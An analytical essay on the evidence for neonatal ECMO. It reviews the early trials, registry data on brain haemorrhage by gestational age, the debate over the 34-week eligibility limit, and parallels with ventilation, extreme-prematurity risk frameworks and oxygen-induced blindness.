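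Bartlett and colleagues also cited evidence beyond the one control infant. Two of the ECMO infants had gone into cardiac arrest before or during surgery to insert the tubes and revived only once the pump was running. After the trial, ten more infants met the criteria. The eight treated with ECMO survived, and the other two died. That made 19 survivors in a row on ECMO. If the true survival rate were 78.5%, a run that long would happen only about 1% of the time (0.785¹⁹ ≈ 0.01). The team concluded that ECMO was better unless conventional care saved more than 78.5% of such infants, which was far above the rate in its past patients.

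The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the historical figure. In the later group that Dworetz and colleagues studied, nine of ten similar infants survived without ECMO, a rate above 78.5%. With only ten infants, the true rate at that hospital could have been anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the study does not refute the Michigan claim, but it shows that doctors needed current controls to settle it.

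### Boston: randomising until the fourth death

The second trial ran in Boston from February 1986 to July 1988. Its design capped the number of deaths. The doctors randomised infants in balanced blocks of four until four in one group had died. They then gave every infant the other treatment until that group had also had four deaths, or had enough survivors to prove the treatment superior.

*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and conventional medical therapy in neonates* (1989), by Pearl O'Rourke and colleagues, reports that four of the ten infants given conventional care in the first phase died, while all nine given ECMO survived. In the second phase, 20 more infants had ECMO and 19 survived, which brought total survival on ECMO to 28 out of 29.

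The controls did much better than the doctors had predicted. If their true risk of death had been 80%, four or fewer deaths among ten would happen in about one trial in 160. The true risk was therefore almost certainly lower than the criteria implied, at least for infants treated in Boston in those years. Place of birth also mattered, since all four controls who died had come from other hospitals and all five born on site survived.

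For the 19 randomised infants, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Ware noted the irony that an ordinary trial with ten infants in each group would have had enough statistical power, and that the 20th infant was due to get ECMO anyway. That infant survived, and including the result would have lowered the p-value to 0.043. The team had avoided the ordinary design because it feared that eight or more of the ten controls would die.

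Ware also calculated how much the results from the 19 infants should change a neutral observer's mind. He started with a probability of one third each for ECMO being worse, equal or better. After the first phase, the probabilities were 1%, 10% and 89%. When he started from the historical mortality of 80% instead, the probability that ECMO was better was 99.6%. The first calculation is more trustworthy, because the results in the trial's own control group had cast doubt on the historical figure. He thought further randomisation was hard to defend on either calculation. The drawback of stopping was that the 20 later infants had no controls from the same period. They were also older at entry than the first 19.

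### The UK trial

Neither American trial ended the argument. British doctors then ran a much larger trial with ordinary randomisation. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) describes 185 infants with an oxygenation index of at least 40, enrolled by 55 hospitals between 1993 and 1995. About half went to one of five specialist centres for possible ECMO, and the rest stayed on intensive conventional care.

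Thirty of the 93 infants in the ECMO group died (32%), compared with 54 of the 92 controls (59%). The relative risk was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.77), and there was about one extra survivor for every three to four infants referred. The steering committee stopped enrolment early, in November 1995, because the advantage was already clear. Only 84% of the ECMO group received ECMO, so the result is the effect of referral, and the effect of ECMO itself may be larger. But trials stopped early tend to exaggerate the difference, because they tend to stop when it is at a high point.

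ECMO might have saved infants only for them to live with severe brain damage. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* (Mugford, Elbourne and Field, 2008), a Cochrane systematic review, includes follow-up of the UK children to the age of seven. Doctors assessed 56 survivors from the ECMO group and 34 from the control group.

| At seven years | ECMO group | Control group |
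|---|---|---|
| Apparently normal | 10 | 2 |
| Impairment without disability | 21 | 15 |
| Disability, not severe | 22 | 17 |
| Severe disability | 3 | 0 |

Three children in the ECMO group were severely disabled and none in the control group were, but many more children in the ECMO group survived. The risk of death or severe disability with ECMO was 0.64 times the risk without it. The benefit was much less certain for infants with a hole in the diaphragm. All 17 such infants in the control group died, and only two of the 18 in the ECMO group were alive without severe disability at age seven.

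The control group's mortality of 59% is also the best check on the 80% figure. These infants met the usual cutoff of 40 on the oxygenation index, and about two in five survived without being sent for ECMO. Comparing the ECMO group with the historical 80% would have suggested that the treatment saved 48 infants in every hundred, whereas comparing it with the trial's control group gives about 26.

### Was it right to randomise?

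Berry thought the Boston trial unethical. He argued that the Michigan results and the earlier patients already gave ample evidence for ECMO, so the doctors should not have assigned infants to any other treatment. Mortality among the Boston controls was below the predicted 80%, but he attributed this to Michigan's patients having been sicker.

Philosophers of medicine later took up the case. *The Parachute Problem* describes two versions of the objection. Robert Truog, a Harvard professor of medical ethics, holds that it is indefensible to deny newborns in a control group a treatment that might save their lives. John Worrall argues that further trials were unethical if the existing evidence was already sufficient, and that whether it was sufficient depends on what one thinks only randomisation can prove.

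The Boston team defended the trial by arguing that doctors were still divided. Some saw ECMO as a breakthrough, while others distrusted the registry's figures and feared brain haemorrhage. Ware drew on the ethicist Benjamin Freedman, who had argued in 1987 that a trial can be justified by "clinical equipoise", a lack of consensus among experts about which treatment is better, even if the treating doctors have a preference. This standard relies on the profession's judgement rather than the individual doctor's, so it does little to reassure a doctor who expects the next baby in the control group to die.

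Both American teams also used randomised consent, in which they assigned the treatment first and then asked permission only from parents whose infant was assigned to ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to spare distraught families a choice they could not fully understand and might later blame themselves for. But the parents of controls had no chance to object, and Ware accepted that withholding information from them raised difficult questions. Mugford and colleagues add that doctors or parents who already know the assignment may act on it and so bias who ends up in each group.

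With hindsight, Berry was right that ECMO saved lives, though the historical figures exaggerated its benefit, as the sceptics had argued. If the UK controls had died at the ECMO group's rate, about 30 of them would have died instead of 54, so getting reliable evidence meant about 24 more deaths. Nobody could have known that number in 1993, and the results from hospitals where nearly all such infants survived on ventilators gave real grounds for doubting ECMO's benefit.

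### The infants the trials left out

All of this evidence comes from infants whom doctors already considered suitable for ECMO.

| Trial | Minimum gestational age | Minimum birth weight | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with conventional care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | None stated | Over 2 kg | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Boston, 1989 (randomised phase) | 38 weeks | 2.5 kg | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
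| UK, 1996 | 35 weeks | 2 kg | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

A fourth trial, in Syracuse, New York, enrolled 28 infants of at least 35 weeks' gestation and 2 kilograms. The Michigan paper gives birth weights but no gestational ages, so one or two of its lighter infants may have been premature. The average gestational age in each of the Boston groups was between 39 and 41 weeks, well above any proposed limit.

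Excluding premature infants from the trials was reasonable after the 1986 Michigan series, in which all eight premature infants had bled. But the trials cannot confirm the age limit, because it was one of their entry criteria. They show that ECMO saves lives among infants born at or near term. They contain no evidence on whether it would help or harm an infant born at 32 weeks. Mugford and colleagues started from the restriction, calling preterm infants unsuitable because of the size of the tubes and the risk of bleeding with heparin, and confined their conclusion to "mature infants".

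The trials do not fully cover the infants above today's limit either. Most centres now accept infants from 34 weeks, but every trial that stated a minimum gestational age set it at 35 weeks or higher. Doctors therefore use ECMO for infants born at 34 weeks based on results from infants born later in pregnancy and records of earlier patients.

Researchers have tested the severity condition more directly. *Pediatric ECMO Research* describes a trial that randomised 41 newborns to start ECMO at an oxygenation index of either 25 or 40. The trial found no difference in hospital charges and was too small to show which cutoff saves more lives, but it did compare the two cutoffs directly. To set the age limit the same way, doctors would have to randomise infants born before and after 34 weeks and find the age at which the benefit disappears.

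The answer would also depend on how good ordinary care was at the time. Suppose half the infants born at 33 weeks would die if they had ECMO. Offering it would reduce deaths if 80% died without it but increase them if only 40% did, even though the risk from ECMO was the same in both cases.

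## Registry evidence and the dispute over lowering the limit

The trials excluded infants born well before 34 weeks, so what doctors know about ECMO below the limit comes from records of infants they treated anyway. Most of these records are in the registry of the Extracorporeal Life Support Organization (ELSO), which holds cases going back to 1976. Later registry studies found much less bleeding in premature infants than the 1986 Michigan review did, and some specialists now want to offer ECMO from 32 weeks. However, registry figures also show that most of the smallest infants still die.

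### What hospitals report

For each patient, a hospital reports details such as gestational age, birth weight, diagnosis, and blood acidity and ventilator settings before ECMO, along with the type of ECMO, any complications and whether the patient survived to leave hospital. *Challenges in Maintaining the Hemostatic Balance in Children Undergoing Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation* (Drop, Wildschut and colleagues, 2020) reports that 430 centres were taking part by 2019. A single hospital may treat fewer than ten very premature infants in a decade, so only pooled records can supply hundreds of cases.

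The registry is less reliable on bleeding in the brain. According to *Neonatal ECMO*, ELSO counts a haemorrhage when the patient needs a transfusion of more than 20 millilitres per kilogram, or more than three units, within a day. Twenty millilitres per kilogram is around a quarter of a newborn's blood. A bleed in the germinal matrix can do serious damage with far less blood loss, so a hospital that applied the definition literally would not report many of these bleeds. Registry rates for bleeding in the central nervous system were 6.4% in newborns with lung failure and 11.5% in those with heart failure. A study of eight hospitals, cited in *Predictors of intracranial hemorrhage in neonatal patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, found intracranial haemorrhage in 22.5% of newborns. Those hospitals may have had sicker patients, but the definition probably explains part of the gap.

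Doctors also miss bleeds because they don't scan every infant. That paper's own data come from 223 newborns treated in Stockholm between 2010 and 2018, and 13% had a haemorrhage confirmed by CT. But 43% of the infants had no brain scan, and the researchers counted them as not having bled. Among infants who had a CT scan, the rate was 28%. The true rate is probably between the two, since doctors always scanned infants with neurological symptoms. Only 5% of the unscanned infants died within 30 days, which suggests that most of the missed bleeds were small. But if doctors watch premature infants more closely, they will find more of the small bleeds in that group, which could distort a comparison between age groups.

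The registry also does not follow children after they leave the hospital. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation in Non-Immune Hydrops fetalis*, a registry study of newborns with severe fluid build-up, had no information on survival, brain development or quality of life after discharge. The registry therefore counts a child who goes home with severe brain damage as a survivor, just like a healthy one.

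### Bleeding at each gestational age

In 1993 Ronald Hirschl and colleagues at Michigan reported reasonable survival in infants born after 32 weeks. Spencer and Mychaliska cite studies with survival of up to 40% in infants as small as 1.6 kilograms. Neither result separated the effect of prematurity on bleeding from the effects of weight and illness.

Hardart and Fackler had enough patients to separate these factors. They used registry records for 4,550 newborns treated between 1992 and 1995, excluding any who had bled before ECMO began. Of these infants, 9.9% had an intracranial haemorrhage. The table gives their odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of bleeding (the number who bled divided by the number who didn't) with the odds for infants born at 38 weeks or later. Drop and colleagues list the unadjusted ratios. The last column converts the adjusted ratios into rates by assuming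 that 7% of the most mature group bled, a figure chosen here to fit the overall rate.

| Gestational age | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted (95% confidence interval) | Illustrative bleeding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 weeks or more | 1 | 1 | 7% |
| 36 to under 38 weeks | 2.5 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.8) | 14% |
| 34 to under 36 weeks | 5.0 | 4.1 (2.9 to 5.8) | 24% |
| Under 34 weeks | 11.6 | 12.1 (6.6 to 22) | 48% |

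Adjusting for other risk factors barely changed the ratios for age, but birth weight stopped being a significant predictor once the researchers took age into account. Neither the type of ECMO nor a drain in the upper end of the jugular vein made a significant difference. The result for the drain counts somewhat against the idea that blocked veins cause many of the bleeds. Hardart and Fackler concluded that an age below 34 weeks "remains a major barrier" to ECMO with the technology of the time.

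The confidence interval for the youngest group is wide enough to suggest that only about 50 of the 4,550 infants were born before 34 weeks. That is still several times as many as in the Michigan review, and a rate near 50% would be well below the eight out of eight reported there.

Hardart and two other colleagues published a second registry study in 2004, covering 1,398 infants born before 37 weeks and treated between 1992 and 2000. According to the Stockholm study, 13% of them bled, as did 26% of those under 32 weeks. The title gives the main finding, that haemorrhage "correlates with conceptional age". Postconceptional age is gestational age at birth plus the infant's age since birth, so an infant born at 32 weeks who goes on ECMO ten days later has a postconceptional age of about 33 and a half weeks. If this is the better predictor, ECMO becomes safer for the infant's brain as it matures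 outside the womb.

The largest study of infants around the limit is *Pushing the boundaries of ECLS* (2017), by Church and colleagues. ECLS, or extracorporeal life support, means ECMO and related treatments. The study used registry data from 1976 to 2008 on 752 infants born at 29 to 34 weeks, and compared those born at 34 weeks, whom most centres would accept, with those born earlier.

| Outcome | Born at 29 to 33 weeks | Born at 34 weeks |
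|---|---|---|
| Survived | 48% | 58% |
| Intracranial haemorrhage | 21% | 17% |
| Cerebral infarction (brain tissue killed by lack of blood) | 22% | 16% |

The difference in infarction was statistically significant, and the difference in survival was borderline (p = 0.05). The difference in haemorrhage was not significant, but this does not show that the rates were equal. The 95% confidence interval for the four-point gap would run from about two points in favour of the younger infants to ten points against them, even if the infants had been split evenly between the groups. Church and colleagues called the differences modest and possibly acceptable, and suggested that birth before 34 weeks need not be an absolute contraindication.

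These results seem to conflict. Drop and colleagues reviewed four studies of gestational age and intracranial haemorrhage, and only Hardart and Fackler's found a significant link. But the other three were ill-suited to detecting one. One matched the infants who bled with controls of the same gestational age, so it could not show a difference in age. The other two, the 2004 study and Church's, included only premature infants, and a link is harder to detect across a narrow range of ages, especially when the recorded age can be off by several days. Within Church's group, lower birth weight predicted haemorrhage and gestational age did not, the reverse of what Hardart and Fackler found across all ages. Weight may be a proxy for maturity here, because a hospital can weigh an infant exactly but often has to estimate when the pregnancy began.

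### A slope with no step at 34 weeks

If something changed abruptly at 34 weeks, infants on either side of the limit would have very different outcomes. In Church's comparison, a fairly direct test of this, survival was ten percentage points lower and haemorrhage four points higher in a group that included infants born as early as 29 weeks.

Hardart and Fackler's odds ratios also fit a smooth slope, roughly doubling with each younger two-week band, from 1 to 2.1 to 4.1. Continued doubling would give about 8 at 32 to 33 weeks and 16 at 30 to 31 weeks. The youngest group combines these ages, and its ratio of 12.1 lies between the two figures, so the same trend can explain the jump from 4.1. In the Stockholm study, each day of earlier birth raised the odds of bleeding by about 4%, which compounds to about 73% over two weeks. This is close to the doubling in the registry, though it comes from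 one hospital some two decades later.

Deaths follow a similar pattern. *How low should we go?* (2025) used registry data on 14,167 newborns who had a single run of ECMO between 2009 and 2019. The odds of death fell by 18% with each additional unit of gestational age, presumably a week, and by 49% with each unit of birth weight, presumably a kilogram. If half of all infants born at 34 weeks died, about 55% of otherwise similar infants born at 33 weeks would die. A regression that fits one straight line would smooth over a sudden jump in risk at a particular age, so this study alone cannot rule one out. But none of the studies gives evidence of such a jump.

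A sharp limit turns this small difference in risk into a large difference in treatment. An infant born at exactly 34 weeks qualifies for ECMO, while one born a day earlier usually does not. The limit also depends only on age. In Hardart and Fackler's model, sepsis multiplied the odds of bleeding by 1.8, treatment with adrenaline by 1.9 and very acidic blood (a pH below 7.0) by 2.5. Compared with a mature infant with none of these risk factors, an infant born at 37 weeks with all three would have about 18 times the odds of bleeding (2.1 × 1.8 × 1.9 × 2.5), and one born at 33 weeks with none would have about 12 times the odds. The age limit excludes only the infant born at 33 weeks, who is less likely to bleed.

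Hardart and Fackler intended their model to predict each infant's risk, and a hospital could base its limit on that prediction instead of age. This would be fairer, but the inputs can change within hours, and doctors who badly want to save a patient could easily persuade themselves that the score will improve, whereas they cannot argue with a birth date. With either measure, risk changes gradually, so the hospital still has to choose a cutoff, and the Michigan doctors gave no maximum acceptable bleeding rate to guide that choice.

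### The case for treating younger infants

Mesas Burgos, Frenckner and Broman (2021) challenge the limit most directly in *Premature and Extracorporeal Life Support*. They reviewed 36 studies and reported that haemorrhage had fallen from 89% to 21% over the decades, while survival among infants born before 34 weeks had risen from 25% to 76%. They argued that birth before 34 weeks might no longer be a contraindication and called for an international task force to revise the guidelines.

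The fall from 89% to 21% is weaker evidence of progress than it appears. The 89% matches the rate among the early Michigan patients born before 35 weeks, and the 21% matches the rate that Church and colleagues found at 29 to 33 weeks, in records that go back to 1976 and so cover the same early years. If the 21% comes from those records, the comparison is between one hospital's small series and an average from many hospitals, and that difference, rather than progress, may explain much of the fall. The reviewers warn of bias from overlapping data, since a hospital's published series may also appear in the registry.

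Newer figures don't show a steady decline either. *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Before 34 Wks' Gestation* (Olutoye, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes 107 newborns treated at one hospital between 2012 and 2022. Eight went on ECMO before 34 weeks. Three of the eight (38%) had an intraventricular haemorrhage, compared with 14% of the others. Five of the eight (63%) survived, as did 61% of the older infants. With so few patients, the true survival rate for the younger group could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, and a difference in bleeding this large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

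Less heparin and better pumps have probably made ECMO safer for premature infants, and the 89% figure clearly overstates the risk that a typical infant below the limit faces today. It is much less certain whether the risk has kept falling since the 1990s.

A Chinese study published in 2026 provides little evidence for lowering the limit, because only two of its 22 premature infants were born below it. Cao and colleagues reported that 17 of the 22 survived (77%), and saw potential for wider use of ECMO in carefully selected infants. The paper compares infants born at 34 weeks or earlier with those born later, but six of the eight it lists in the younger group were born at 34 weeks. Of the other two, the one born at 32 weeks died after doctors withdrew support, and the one born at 33 weeks survived with an intracranial haemorrhage and delayed development.

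A separate problem is that the haemorrhage rate covers only survivors. The doctors found bleeding in five of the 17 surviving infants (29%), who had MRI scans after coming off ECMO. The paper gives no clear count for the five who died. The rate for all 22 would be 23% if none of those five had bled and 45% if all had. Leaving out the dead is likely to make a treatment look safer, because bleeding can kill an infant or lead doctors to stop treatment. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Survival is 77% in the results but 73% in the discussion, and the youngest infant was born at 32 weeks according to the text but at 29 according to a table.

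*How low should we go?* provides the strongest evidence for caution. Among infants born at 30 to 31 weeks who weighed 1.5 to 2 kilograms, 70 to 75% died in hospital. Mortality in Church's younger group was 52%, but that group included infants born at 32 and 33 weeks. The newer study also covered all newborns with a single ECMO run, whatever their illness, and heart patients generally do worse than lung patients.

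These figures do not prove that ECMO is wrong for the smallest infants. According to the paper, up to a quarter of them may survive. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many would have survived on ventilators. Neither the optimists nor the sceptics know that number, because the UK trial included only infants born at 35 weeks or later, and the registry has no figure for equally ill infants of 30 weeks who did not have ECMO.

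Most proposals for change are correspondingly modest. Wild, Hedrick and Rintoul (2020), in *Reconsidering ECMO in Premature Neonates*, recommend deciding case by case, provided everyone understands the risks. *ECMO for premature neonates* (2023) proposes lowering the limit only to 32 weeks, and only in hospitals that treat many ECMO patients and report their results rigorously to the registry.

### How doctors' choices shape the data

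Doctors offer ECMO to most infants above the limit who are ill enough and have no other contraindication. Below it, they make exceptions, usually for infants who seem likely to do well. Cao and colleagues' results therefore come from a selected group of infants and hospitals. Their centres considered only infants of at least 32 weeks and 1.8 kilograms, and turned away any who already had a grade III or IV haemorrhage. Only six of the 23 centres in their network treated premature infants at all, and these were probably among the more experienced.

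This can be misleading. Suppose 100 infants born at 32 weeks are ill enough for ECMO. Thirty are fairly strong, with good weights and clear brain scans, and 70 are weaker.

| | 30 stronger infants | 70 weaker infants | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors without ECMO | 12 (40%) | 14 (20%) | 26 |
| Survivors with ECMO | 18 (60%) | 7 (10%) | 25 |

If doctors treat only the stronger 30 of the 100 infants, the registry will show a survival rate of 60%. Although only 26% of all 100 would survive without ECMO, the registry's higher rate doesn't justify lowering the limit. If hospitals treated everyone, 25 infants would survive, one fewer than if they treated nobody. The policy already in force is the best one in this example, because 32 infants survive when doctors treat the stronger 30 and leave the rest on ventilators. The registry would also show 60% if ECMO made no difference to the stronger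 infants and 60% of them would have lived anyway.

Selection may also make ECMO look worse in the registry than it would be for the average infant below 34 weeks, because some doctors may break the rule only when an infant is about to die. Nobody can tell from the records which kind of selection dominates. Because the selection changes at exactly 34 weeks, it could hide a real step in risk at that age. The similar outcomes in Church's two groups may mean that 33-week infants tolerate ECMO nearly as well as 34-week infants, or that doctors chose the 33-week infants most likely to do well.

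Researchers could use the limit itself to test whether ECMO saves lives at that age. Infants born a few days before 34 weeks differ very little from those born a few days after, but doctors routinely offer ECMO only to the older ones. Researchers could record every infant near the limit who was ill enough to qualify, whether or not the infant had ECMO, and compare overall mortality on the two sides. Clearly higher mortality just below the limit would mean that ECMO saves lives at that age and the limit should come down, while lower mortality there would mean that the limit should go up. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It needs many patients, accurate gestational ages, and records of the infants whom doctors turned down for ECMO. ELSO's registry has no records of those infants because it includes only patients who went on ECMO.

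### Different limits at different hospitals

The rules vary because no study has settled the question. ELSO's *Guidelines for Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (2013) treated 34 weeks as a relative limit, but ELSO has since described that limit as historical and the results at 29 to 33 weeks as modestly worse but clinically acceptable.

Individual hospitals can be stricter. Children's Minnesota's *Criteria for Neonatal ECMO*, a form dated October 2014, lists birth before 34 weeks among its exclusions and mentions no exceptions. Another hospital's protocol, *NCCC PICU ECMO Communication 2023*, also starts at 34 weeks but notes "some variability" and asks doctors to call for a consultation if they are unsure.

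At Michigan, where the limit began, Spencer and Mychaliska now give two thresholds. They keep 34 weeks and 2 kilograms as relative contraindications in their text, but their table, adapted from a 2021 article, lists 29 weeks and 1.5 kilograms. Read together, these set a lower limit that doctors should not cross and leave 29 to 33 weeks to their judgement. Twenty-nine weeks is also the youngest age in Church's study, so the lower limit may only reflect a lack of data on younger infants. For infants below 28 weeks, the Michigan group is developing a different device, an artificial placenta.

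| Rule | Age below which it applies | Weight below which it applies | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSO, 2013 | 34 weeks, counting time since birth | 2 kg | Relative contraindication |
| Children's Minnesota | 34 weeks at birth | 1.7 kg | Exclusion |
| *NCCC PICU ECMO Communication 2023* | 34 weeks at birth | 2 kg | Consult if in doubt |
| Spencer and Mychaliska, text | 34 weeks | 2 kg | Relative contraindication |
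| Spencer and Mychaliska, table | 29 weeks | 1.5 kg | Contraindication |

Two 34-week limits can treat the same infant differently if they count age differently. ELSO used postmenstrual age, which, like postconceptional age in the ECMO studies, includes the time since birth, and cited Hardart's 2004 paper in support. Children's Minnesota lists the same paper among its references but counts only gestational age at birth. An infant born at 33 weeks and three days who deteriorates five days later therefore meets ELSO's limit but is permanently excluded at Children's Minnesota. Waiting for an infant to mature helps only to a point, because ELSO also made more than 10 to 14 days on a ventilator a relative contraindication. An infant born at 32 weeks and ventilated from birth would reach 34 weeks after 14 days, the upper end of that range.

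Weight limits add to the variation. An infant born at 35 weeks and weighing 1.8 kilograms meets the Minnesota criteria but has a relative contraindication under ELSO's. An infant born at 33 weeks and weighing 2.1 kilograms is ineligible under Minnesota's form, but the NCCC protocol invites a telephone call and the Michigan paper supports considering treatment. Whether such an infant gets ECMO can depend on which hospital is nearest.

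This variation could at least produce evidence if hospitals with different rules kept comparable records of every infant they considered for ECMO. The proposal in *ECMO for premature neonates* would improve the data on infants of 32 and 33 weeks' gestation who receive ECMO, but hospitals would also have to report the infants they refuse to treat with it.

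## Ventilation and oxygen: two other ways of setting a limit

Infants ill enough for ECMO are normally already on a ventilator and breathing extra oxygen. Both treatments can injure the most premature infants, but the risk of haemorrhage never led doctors to set a minimum gestational age for either. They changed how they ventilated infants, and for those at the edge of survival they came to rely on an estimate of each baby's chances. They limited the dose of oxygen, and that limit may have killed far more infants than it saved from blindness.

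### Ventilators came before brain scans

Ventilators for premature infants spread during the 1960s and 1970s, when doctors often had no way of seeing a bleed in a living infant's brain. In *Incidence and evolution of subependymal and intraventricular hemorrhage* (1978), Papile and colleagues reported CT scans of 46 consecutive infants who weighed less than 1.5 kilograms at birth. They found IVH in 20 of the infants (43%), including 9 of the 29 who survived and 11 of the 17 who died. Seven of the nine survivors with IVH had shown no clinical sign of it.

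The infants who bled were not significantly more likely to have needed help with breathing. This is only weak evidence that ventilators don't contribute to bleeding, because the study covered just 46 infants and could easily have missed real effects. It also found no significant difference in gestational age, yet gestational age had the strongest link with severe bleeding of all the factors examined in *Perinatal factors associated with severe intracranial hemorrhage* (2001), which covered 12,578 premature infants.

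By 1978 ventilators were part of ordinary care. ECMO was still rare, and doctors used it more often only once they could scan for bleeding at the bedside. That timing may partly explain why only ECMO got an age limit, but the consequences of refusing treatment probably mattered more. An infant refused ECMO stayed on a ventilator and had some chance of living, whereas an infant who could not breathe and was refused a ventilator would usually die.

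Doctors therefore tried to make ventilation less harmful. Since high ventilator pressure may contribute to bleeding, lower pressure should reduce it. Spencer and Mychaliska describe the gentler approach now in use, in which doctors avoid putting a tube in the windpipe if they can, use the lowest workable ventilator settings, tolerate somewhat more carbon dioxide in the blood and take the tube out early. They credit this approach with better survival and less chronic lung disease, but not specifically with less bleeding.

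Severe bleeding did become much less common over two decades. The 2001 study found it in 2.9% of infants born before 35 weeks and in 7.1% of those weighing 1.5 kilograms or less, but could not establish why it had declined. Severe bleeding was no less common in infants whose mothers had received steroids before the birth, and it was more common in infants given surfactant, presumably because doctors gave surfactant to those with the worst lungs.

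Milder bleeding is still common. *Cranial Ultrasonography* reports worldwide IVH rates of 20 to 38% for infants born before 28 weeks and 15% for those born at 28 to 32 weeks. *Intraventricular hemorrhage profile in very low birth weight preterm infants* reports that in Brazil, 30.4% of very small infants born before 34 weeks had IVH between 2013 and 2018, and a third of those cases were severe. The ECMO registry's rate for infants born at 29 to 33 weeks was 21%. These rates are not directly comparable because the registry misses many small bleeds and the gestational ages differ. Doctors routinely ventilate infants who have a substantial risk of haemorrhage, so a high bleeding rate has not been enough by itself to rule out a treatment.

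### From weeks to estimated risk

For babies born at 22 to 26 weeks, doctors and parents must decide whether to start intensive care. British guidance from 2008 based this decision on gestational age alone. In 2019 the British Association of Perinatal Medicine (BAPM) replaced it with a framework based on risk, described by Mactier, Bates and colleagues in *Perinatal management of extreme preterm birth before 27 weeks of gestation*. Under this framework, doctors estimate the chance that a baby will die or survive with severe impairment despite intensive care. Severe impairment means an IQ below 55, cerebral palsy that prevents walking without an aid, blindness or profound hearing loss.

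| Risk band | Chance of death or severe impairment with intensive care | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | Over 90% | Comfort care only |
| High | 50 to 90% | Depends mainly on the parents' wishes |
| Moderate | Under 50% | Intensive care |

The estimate starts from gestational age and then accounts for other factors. A well-grown girl whose mother received steroids, born in a hospital with a neonatal intensive care unit, has better prospects than an undersized twin boy born elsewhere at the same gestational age.

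BAPM's revised framework, *Perinatal Management of Extreme Preterm Birth Before 27 Weeks of Gestation* (2026), gives enough data to work out where an average baby falls. The survival figures are for births in England and Wales in 2020 and 2021, and the impairment figures are for earlier births. The last column combines them.

| Weeks at birth | Survived, if given intensive care | Severely impaired, among survivors | Died or severely impaired |
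|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 21% | 1 in 3 | 86% |
| 23 | 42% | 1 in 4 | 68% |
| 24 | 69% | 1 in 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 78% | 1 in 9 | 30% |
| 26 | 85% | 1 in 12 | 22% |

An average baby born at 22 weeks is just inside the high-risk band, so one serious disadvantage can move it into the band where doctors do not offer intensive care. The risk estimate for 22 weeks is also the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for survival is 15% to 27%, and that uncertainty alone means the combined risk could be anywhere from 82% to 90%. Only 20 children born at 22 weeks had a recorded follow-up at two years. At 24 weeks, the framework gives the rate of severe impairment as one in five in one place and one in seven in another, but the average baby is in the moderate band with either rate.

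The working group set the boundaries of 50% and 90% by consensus. Mactier and colleagues admit there is "no objective way" to separate extremely high risk from high risk, and families disagree about which outcomes are unacceptable. But the group stated numbers, which the Michigan doctors had not done for bleeding on ECMO. It also left a wide middle band in which the parents' values determine the decision.

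Both versions of the framework still rule out intensive care before 22 weeks of gestation. The 2026 revision kept the three bands but used firmer language about the highest-risk babies, after feedback that doctors could misread the original. Its summary states that doctors should not offer these babies intensive care, whereas the 2019 summary called comfort care the "usual management". The revision also counts birth in the first half of the 22nd week as a disadvantage. An early ultrasound scan dates a pregnancy to within five days in 95% of cases, so it cannot reliably distinguish the first half of a week from the second.

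### When a prognosis makes itself true

A baby born at 22 weeks who does not get intensive care will die. If doctors include those deaths when they estimate the chance of survival, the estimate will look like a reason to withhold treatment from the next baby. In England and Wales, 39 babies born at 22 weeks in 2020 and 2021 survived to leave neonatal care. The survival rate depends on whether the total includes babies who did not get intensive care.

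| Group of babies | Number | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Alive when labour began | 477 | 8% |
| Born alive | 319 | 12% |
| Given intensive care | 183 | 21% |
| Admitted to a neonatal unit | 134 | 29% |

All four rates are correct, but parents deciding whether to ask for treatment need the third. Mactier and colleagues chose it for that reason, noting that mortality is 100% among babies who get only comfort care.

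The third rate can mislead in the other direction. Doctors gave no intensive care to 136 of the babies born alive. If those babies had been treated and had survived at the same rate as the others who were, another 29 would have lived. Treatment would probably have saved fewer than that, because doctors are more likely to treat babies who seem strong. The same selection distorts the ECMO registry.

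The results of treating more babies are better evidence. After the 2019 framework appeared, the number of babies born at 22 weeks who received intensive care and were admitted to a neonatal unit roughly tripled. So did the number of survivors, from 13 in 2018 and 2019 to 39 in the following two years. A larger share of babies born at 22 weeks now had risk factors such as a weight under 500 grams or no steroids before birth. BAPM reports that survival was unchanged in 2023 even though admissions had kept rising. Many of the earlier deaths were therefore avoidable. However, all the survivors had chronic lung disease, and only about one in ten babies admitted at 22 weeks went home without some other major complication.

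Comparisons between countries suggest the same thing. Of babies born alive at 22 weeks, 12% survived in the UK, 24% in the US, 39% in Sweden and 46% in Japan. Among those admitted to intensive care, about 30% survived in the UK and 51% in Japan. Excluding babies who were never admitted therefore reduces Japan's advantage over the UK from nearly fourfold to less than twofold. The American and Japanese data come from selected hospitals, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

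Risk bands can still create the same problem. If doctors never treat babies whose estimated risk is above 90%, they will not find out when better care has lowered that risk. BAPM suggests national registries of outcomes, but British doctors would also need to make exceptions to the rule or see results from countries that treat such babies. The problem is less severe for ECMO, because infants turned down for it can survive on a ventilator.

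### Oxygen and blindness

By 1900, doctors were giving oxygen to premature infants who turned blue. In the 1940s they began giving it to premature infants who looked well. Research published in 1942 had suggested that a premature infant could be short of oxygen without turning blue, and doctors hoped a steady supply would prevent brain damage. After the Second World War, manufacturers built incubators that could hold high concentrations of oxygen.

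In February 1941 a Boston paediatrician noticed that a three-month-old girl, born prematurely, seemed unable to see. She had a grey membrane behind the lens of each eye, a condition doctors named retrolental fibroplasia and now call retinopathy of prematurity. It had blinded about 10,000 children by 1953, according to *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, a history by the paediatrician William Silverman on Neonatology on the Web. High levels of oxygen made the retina's developing blood vessels wither. The vessels later grew back in disorder, and in the worst cases they bled and formed scar tissue that detached the retina.

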